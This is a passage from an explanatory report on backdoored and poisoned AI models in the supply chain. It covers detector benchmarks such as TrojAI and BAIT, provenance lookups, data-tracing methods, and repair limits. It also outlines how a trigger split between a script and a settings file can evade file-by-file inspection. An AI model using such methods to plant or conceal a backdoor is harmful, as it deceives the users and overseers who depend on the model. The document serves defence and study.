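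An inherited backdoor would pass too. A replay of F's fine-tuning starts from B's weights without checking them, so Company Two could prove that it fine-tuned F honestly and still deliver a backdoored model. B's developer would have to undergo a similar audit and show an auditor its training data and code, which many companies treat as trade secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

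### Scanning the finished model

A buyer can also inspect the model itself, without relying on anything its maker wrote. TrojAI was set up to test how well this works. Reese and colleagues report that its testers built 19,264 models for tasks from recognising images to answering questions, and put backdoors in about half of them. The largest model had 9 billion weights.

In each round of testing, research teams received practice models and then submitted a detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection, so the teams could not examine those models by hand. The main metric was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

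The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when there are similar models to compare with. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, particularly as the models grew. These were the best results listed for trigger inversion in five of the rounds:

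| Task | Date of round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Locating objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Analysing network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence because the round had only 12 hidden models. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, looks for the backdoor's response rather than its trigger. Many backdoors make a model produce one particular response, and given the first word of that response, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a sentence that the model completes with unusually high confidence.

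In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the same task. But its developers had fine-tuned 110 of those models themselves, and the attacks they describe used fixed responses. BAIT would probably work poorly on the TrojAI model that generated a new advertisement for each question, because that model had no fixed response to find.

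Less reliable backdoors were also harder to detect. To qualify for the language-model round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the top four detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can use the trigger thousands of times doesn't need it to work 95% of the time. In an earlier round on answering questions, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection, so the effect may depend on the type of model or detector.

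False alarms would be a bigger problem on a public hub than in TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If ten of 10,000 models have backdoors, the scanner will flag nine or ten of them along with about 500 clean models, and someone will have to work out which alarms are real.

A provenance record could make scanning more accurate. If F's record correctly names B, a tester can compare F with other models fine-tuned from B, the kind of reference set that weight analysis needs. This would help find a backdoor that Company Two added, but would help much less with an inherited one, since the other models might have it too.

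None of TrojAI's results contradict the undetectability theorem. The detectors were mostly designed for simpler backdoors, and Reese and colleagues leave cryptographically hidden ones to future research. They also report that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, so a buyer who finds one can't be confident of repairing the file.

### Attacks split between two files

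A scanner that examines only the weights can miss an attack in the files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed two text files of the kind that often come with a model, without touching the weights or training data. One was a script that prepares prompts and formats the answers, and the other was a settings file that the script reads. The script altered the model's answers only if the two files matched in a particular way. Strictly speaking, the model has no backdoor, but the user sees the same result as if it did.

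The attack, which splits the trigger between a settings file and a script, was tested on 15 language and vision-language systems and compared with simpler versions that put the whole trigger in one of the two files. The simpler versions worked, but an inspector could easily spot them. In the split version, the settings file contained only hashes, which reveal nothing on their own, and the script looked harmless to someone who checked one file at a time.

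The demonstration is more convincing as a warning about inspections than as a practical attack on strangers. The script must contain code that checks a condition and changes the output, which a careful reader might question. The attack also needs a secret key that is in neither published file. Arif and colleagues supply it through the settings of the machine that runs the model, but an attacker who can change those settings already has some access to that machine.

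A component list for P could include both files, with the correct hashes, without showing that they are dangerous together. Checking every combination is impractical for a large product, since the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would make about 66 million pairs. The G7's field for how data moves between components would help, because it could show that the script reads this settings file and that a reviewer should examine the two together. A signature on the folder would not help if the signer had written both files as an attack.

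## Finding affected models and the cause after a discovery

Provenance records become more useful once somebody has discovered an attack by other means. Suppose researchers announce that an attacker planted pages in D1, the web corpus, to give models a backdoor. A forward lookup would go like this:

1. Find every model trained on the poisoned version of D1. The announcement has to give the date of the crawl, because an earlier version may be clean. This search finds base model B, if B's developer listed D1.
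2. Find every model whose record names B as its parent, such as F.
3. Find the compressed and converted copies of F, such as Q.
4. Find every product that runs one of these files, such as P.

This produces a list of models that might be backdoored, but B's developer may have filtered out the planted pages, and fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor in F. Testing is much easier after the discovery because the planted pages probably contain the trigger, which someone can type into F. A normal answer wouldn't prove that F has no backdoor, since the attacker may have used more than one trigger.

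### How gaps add up

The lookup depends on four links: D1 to B, B to F, F to Q and Q to P. As an illustration, suppose that each link has a 90% chance of appearing in the records, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain is complete is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. For a chain of eight links it would be 43%.

Gaps in real records are probably not independent, because a developer who skips one field tends to skip others. The position of a gap also matters. If P's seller forgot to list Q, the search misses one product, but if B's developer left out D1, the search stops at the first step and misses everything built on B, no matter how good the later records are.

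### Missing and mistaken parents

On Hugging Face, the real figure is far below 90%. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent model for only 25.8%. The most downloaded fifth of models did better, but 54.3% of them still lacked this information. At a rate of 25.8%, again assuming independence, the records would contain both the link from B to F and the link from F to Q about 7% of the time.

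It is much less clear how often the declared parents are wrong. Lan and colleagues warn that users often copy this information from other models' pages, but give no error rate. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) comes closest to measuring the problem. It examined 500 randomly chosen model cards and estimated that, of those with useful information about a model's origins, fewer than half named its actual parent. Many named only the original base model.

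If Q's card names B instead of F, a search for B's descendants still finds Q. But if the problem began with F, a search for F's descendants would miss Q.

Some declared parent models are impossible to look up. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to discard parents that uploaders had identified only by a generic name or a folder on their own computer. It had 35,101 usable parent-child pairs from declared information, and 141,669 after a program filled in missing details. The larger set would give investigators more leads, but some of the added links may be wrong.

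Accurate records can also fail when someone combines them. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, checked a public collection of data about Hugging Face models, which researchers use to test recommendation programs. The model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct was number 17166 in one file and 366541 in another, so programs that matched the files by number attached facts about an unrelated app to the model. Three of the collection's four graphs had this problem, and in two of them no facts reached the right model. Every file passed the routine checks, but comparing the names exposed the error in seconds. A forward lookup that joins records from many companies could easily go wrong in the same way.

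Few people seem to do this kind of tracing at all. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. On learning that a parent model might be flawed, both groups relied more on testing their own models than on tracing dependencies. Testing is sensible if the trigger is known, but a company first has to know which of its models to test. (The response rates were only about 7% and 5%, so the results may not be typical.)

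### Models that influence each other through data

A complete list of F's parents can still leave out most of the models that shaped it, because developers now use other models to write training examples, filter web pages and grade answers. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built ModSleuth, an AI system that traces these connections through papers, model cards and code. They tested it on four language models with unusually thorough public documentation.

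ModSleuth found 1,654 connections that a second AI model could confirm from the cited documents. Only 28 involved one model inheriting another's weights. In 350 cases, a model or dataset had helped generate, filter or otherwise process training data. Some chains were eight links long, and the developers had not known about several of the connections.

Meta's Llama 3 helped select training data for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face whose model card does not mention Llama. A version of Llama 3 rated the educational value of web pages, and developers used its ratings to train a filter. The filter selected pages for a mathematics dataset that was used to train SmolLM3. If someone found a backdoor in that version of Llama 3, a search for its fine-tuned descendants would miss SmolLM3.

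It might not matter in this case, because choosing web pages is probably a weak way to pass on a backdoor. Models that write training examples are a bigger concern, given the experiments on subliminal learning. DR Tulu, another of the four models, was trained partly on data from a system that uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, although the main text of its paper names only OpenAI models as the source. Because ModSleuth reads only public documents, the real number of connections is probably higher.

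### A search for 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, carried out something close to a real forward lookup. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for reasons such as malicious code in the file or a backdoor in the architecture. They then searched for the models' names in four places:

| Where they searched | Flagged models found | What used them |
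|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages published on GitHub | 68 | 185 packages |
| Declared parents on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

The search shows that forward lookup is feasible when people use a model under its original name. It also shows that a model can remain in circulation despite warnings. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, still appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps.

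The numbers don't reliably show how many victims there were. The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one Hugging Face made for software tests, and a model's name in someone's code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. But the search would have missed renamed copies, private code and fine-tuned models whose makers left the parent field blank, so the 419 descendants are probably a small part of the total.

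Most of these flaws would also be easier to fix than a poisoned model. Four of the classifier's 24 fine-tuned descendants had already switched to SafeTensors, which protects against malicious code but not against a backdoor in the weights.

### Inferring descent when the record is missing

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so an investigator can often recognise a descendant of B without any record. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with samples from possible parents. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

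In a test on 15 models, each compared with eight possible parents, the method identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms on the 107 unrelated pairs. It can also handle compressed files. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape.

These results are excellent, but the test was very small. It found no errors in 107 tries, so the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,750 false matches across all of Hugging Face. At two minutes per model, scanning the whole site would take one computer about ten years, though a hub could split the work among many machines.

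Another test of the weights, in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), correctly identified every known family relationship among 25 selected models. But P's seller may let outsiders query a model but not download it. For such cases, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the suspect model's answers with those of a possible parent. A descendant's answers are usually closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. The test's matches were correct 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. In a search of a whole hub, where most models are unrelated to B, a larger share of the matches would be false.

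B's developer could use a stricter test if it recorded the order of B's training examples. Language models memorize recent examples better than early ones, and traces of this pattern survive in their descendants. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's behaviour follows the recorded order. The test's main advantage is that the investigator can set in advance a limit on the chance of a false accusation.

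Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may be able to defeat these tests. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that attackers have evaded similar ones. *Stemma* (2026), another test based on a model's answers, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it. Evasion is a smaller problem for forward lookup than for catching people who steal models, because most developers who leave the parent field blank are probably careless rather than dishonest.

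Distillation is a bigger gap because a model trained only on B's answers inherits none of B's weights, and modelDNA therefore cannot link it to B. None of these tests would show that an unrelated model had also trained on D1, so investigators still need the developer's records for that.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The LAION-5B case shows how a dataset withdrawal works in practice, although it was not a poisoning attack. The dataset's makers collected the addresses of illegal images along with billions of others, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had put those images online to influence a model.

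LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023, the same month the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links.

The dataset listed web addresses, so LAION could clean it fairly easily by comparing the entries with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal material and deleting the matches. People who still had the old version of the dataset could compare it with the new one and delete the same entries.

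Deleting them did not change any model that had already trained on the images. The makers of Stable Diffusion had publicly named LAION-5B as training data, so it was easy to identify as an affected model. But other people had built many more models on Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all, so withdrawing them depended on each distributor. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Other users continued to host copies, and people could keep using the ones they had downloaded.

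### From a misbehaving product to the stage that caused it

Investigators sometimes have to work in the other direction. Suppose P reveals customers' details whenever a message contains a certain phrase. If the records name the exact files behind P, and the investigators can get copies, they can try the phrase on each one:

| Files that misbehave | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| None of them | P's server, or the scripts and settings around the model |
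| Q only | The compression, or a doctored copy of Q |
| Q and F | D3, or an edit to F's weights |
| Q, F and B | D1, D2, or an edit to B's weights |

This can narrow the search in an afternoon, but it isn't conclusive. If the attacker designed the backdoor to work only after compression, Q alone would misbehave even though the cause was introduced at an earlier stage. B may also be too unpolished to follow the kind of request that triggers the backdoor in F.

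### From bad behaviour to training examples

If the evidence points to D3, the next step is to find the bad examples among its 40,000. The best-known early method is Poison Forensics, which Shan and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), it starts from a single input the model got wrong. It sorts the training data into clusters, discards those that don't seem responsible for the error, and repeats the process on the rest. The 2024 paper found that the method worked less well when the training data was unbalanced, for example with far more pictures of cats than dogs.

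Language models need different methods, because a poisoned example may look almost the same as a clean one. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers sampled 5,000 question-and-answer examples and poisoned 250 of them (5%) by adding the letters "TY" to the start of the question and changing the sentiment of the answer. After fine-tuning a model on the data, they used their program to find the examples responsible for the model's response to a prompt that set off the backdoor. Its precision was nearly 100%, meaning that almost everything it flagged was poisoned. Older methods, which compare examples by how they would change the weights, did poorly.

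This is encouraging for fine-tuning datasets like D3, but finding poison in a pretraining corpus is much harder. D1 might contain the same number of poisoned documents among 155 million, and a program that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the clean ones would produce about 15,500 false positives.

Finding out who supplied the poison may be enough. *UTrace* (2024) ranks the people or organisations that contributed training data by how likely each is to have caused an error. Its researchers tested it against ten attacks, usually with ten contributors. A company could use this approach on D3 only if it had recorded which contractor wrote each example.

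The methods differ mainly in what somebody must have kept:

| Method | What it finds | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Training examples | The model, all its training data and one misclassified input |
| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | Fine-tuning examples | The model's internals, the fine-tuning data and a prompt that sets off the behaviour |
| *UTrace* | Contributors | The training data, divided by contributor |
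| *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* | Participants in shared training | Copies of the model and of each participant's updates, saved during training |

The last method is for federated learning, in which participants train a model together without sharing their data. Developers often don't keep the information these methods need. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of backdoors in code-completion models, notes that earlier methods fail on these models because nobody stores the necessary information during training.

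The investigator may not have the training data either. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that an attacker may have deleted it, and that people who examine a freely downloadable model usually never had it. A good record only partly replaces the data, because nobody can recreate D3 from its hash. A company that wants to investigate later may benefit more from keeping the data than from describing it in more detail.

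### Why a model is harder to repair than software

A company that finds a flaw in a software library can usually install a fixed version and leave the rest of the program alone. B, by contrast, has no part that corresponds to the planted pages in D1. Those pages influenced the weights together with everything else in the corpus, so deleting them from D1 does not change B.

The most reliable remedy is to train B again without the poison. If B's developer saved copies during training, it could in principle restart from the last copy made before the first poisoned document, but this may avoid very little retraining. If 250 poisoned documents were spread at random through the training run, the first would appear, on average, only 0.4% of the way through. Restarting would avoid much more retraining if all the poisoned documents came from a dataset that the developer added near the end.

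Retraining B also creates work for everyone downstream. The new B has different weights, so F's maker has to repeat the fine-tuning and tests, somebody has to compress the new F, and P's seller has to check that the product still works. If the poison was in D3, B is unaffected and the repair takes much less work.

Removing the backdoor from the existing weights would avoid most of this, but nobody can yet do it reliably, and more training on clean data doesn't always help. P's seller could quickly block the trigger phrase while waiting for a better fix. This is worth doing, but it protects only P, and only against that phrase.

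A user can also switch to an unrelated model, which may be the fastest solution for a small company. One software developer in Ajibode and colleagues' survey described a process of containing the problem, evaluating it and "ultimately" changing the model.

Withdrawing the old files is harder than replacing them. A hub can delete B's page and use B's hash to find identical copies under other names, but fine-tuned and compressed versions have different hashes. Lan and colleagues built a storage system that computes a hash and a similarity fingerprint for each block of weights, so that a hub can avoid storing nearly the same data twice. A hub might also use the fingerprints to find models that share much of B, although Lan and colleagues found that a block's closest match is often in a model other than the declared parent.

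None of this reaches copies on private computers. The developer of a freely downloadable model often has no list of its users, whereas a drug manufacturer knows which wholesalers bought a contaminated lot. Hugging Face lets developers require people to share their contact details before downloading a model. If B's developer had required this, it could email everyone who downloaded B there, but not the people who got B from somebody else or who only use F, Q or P.
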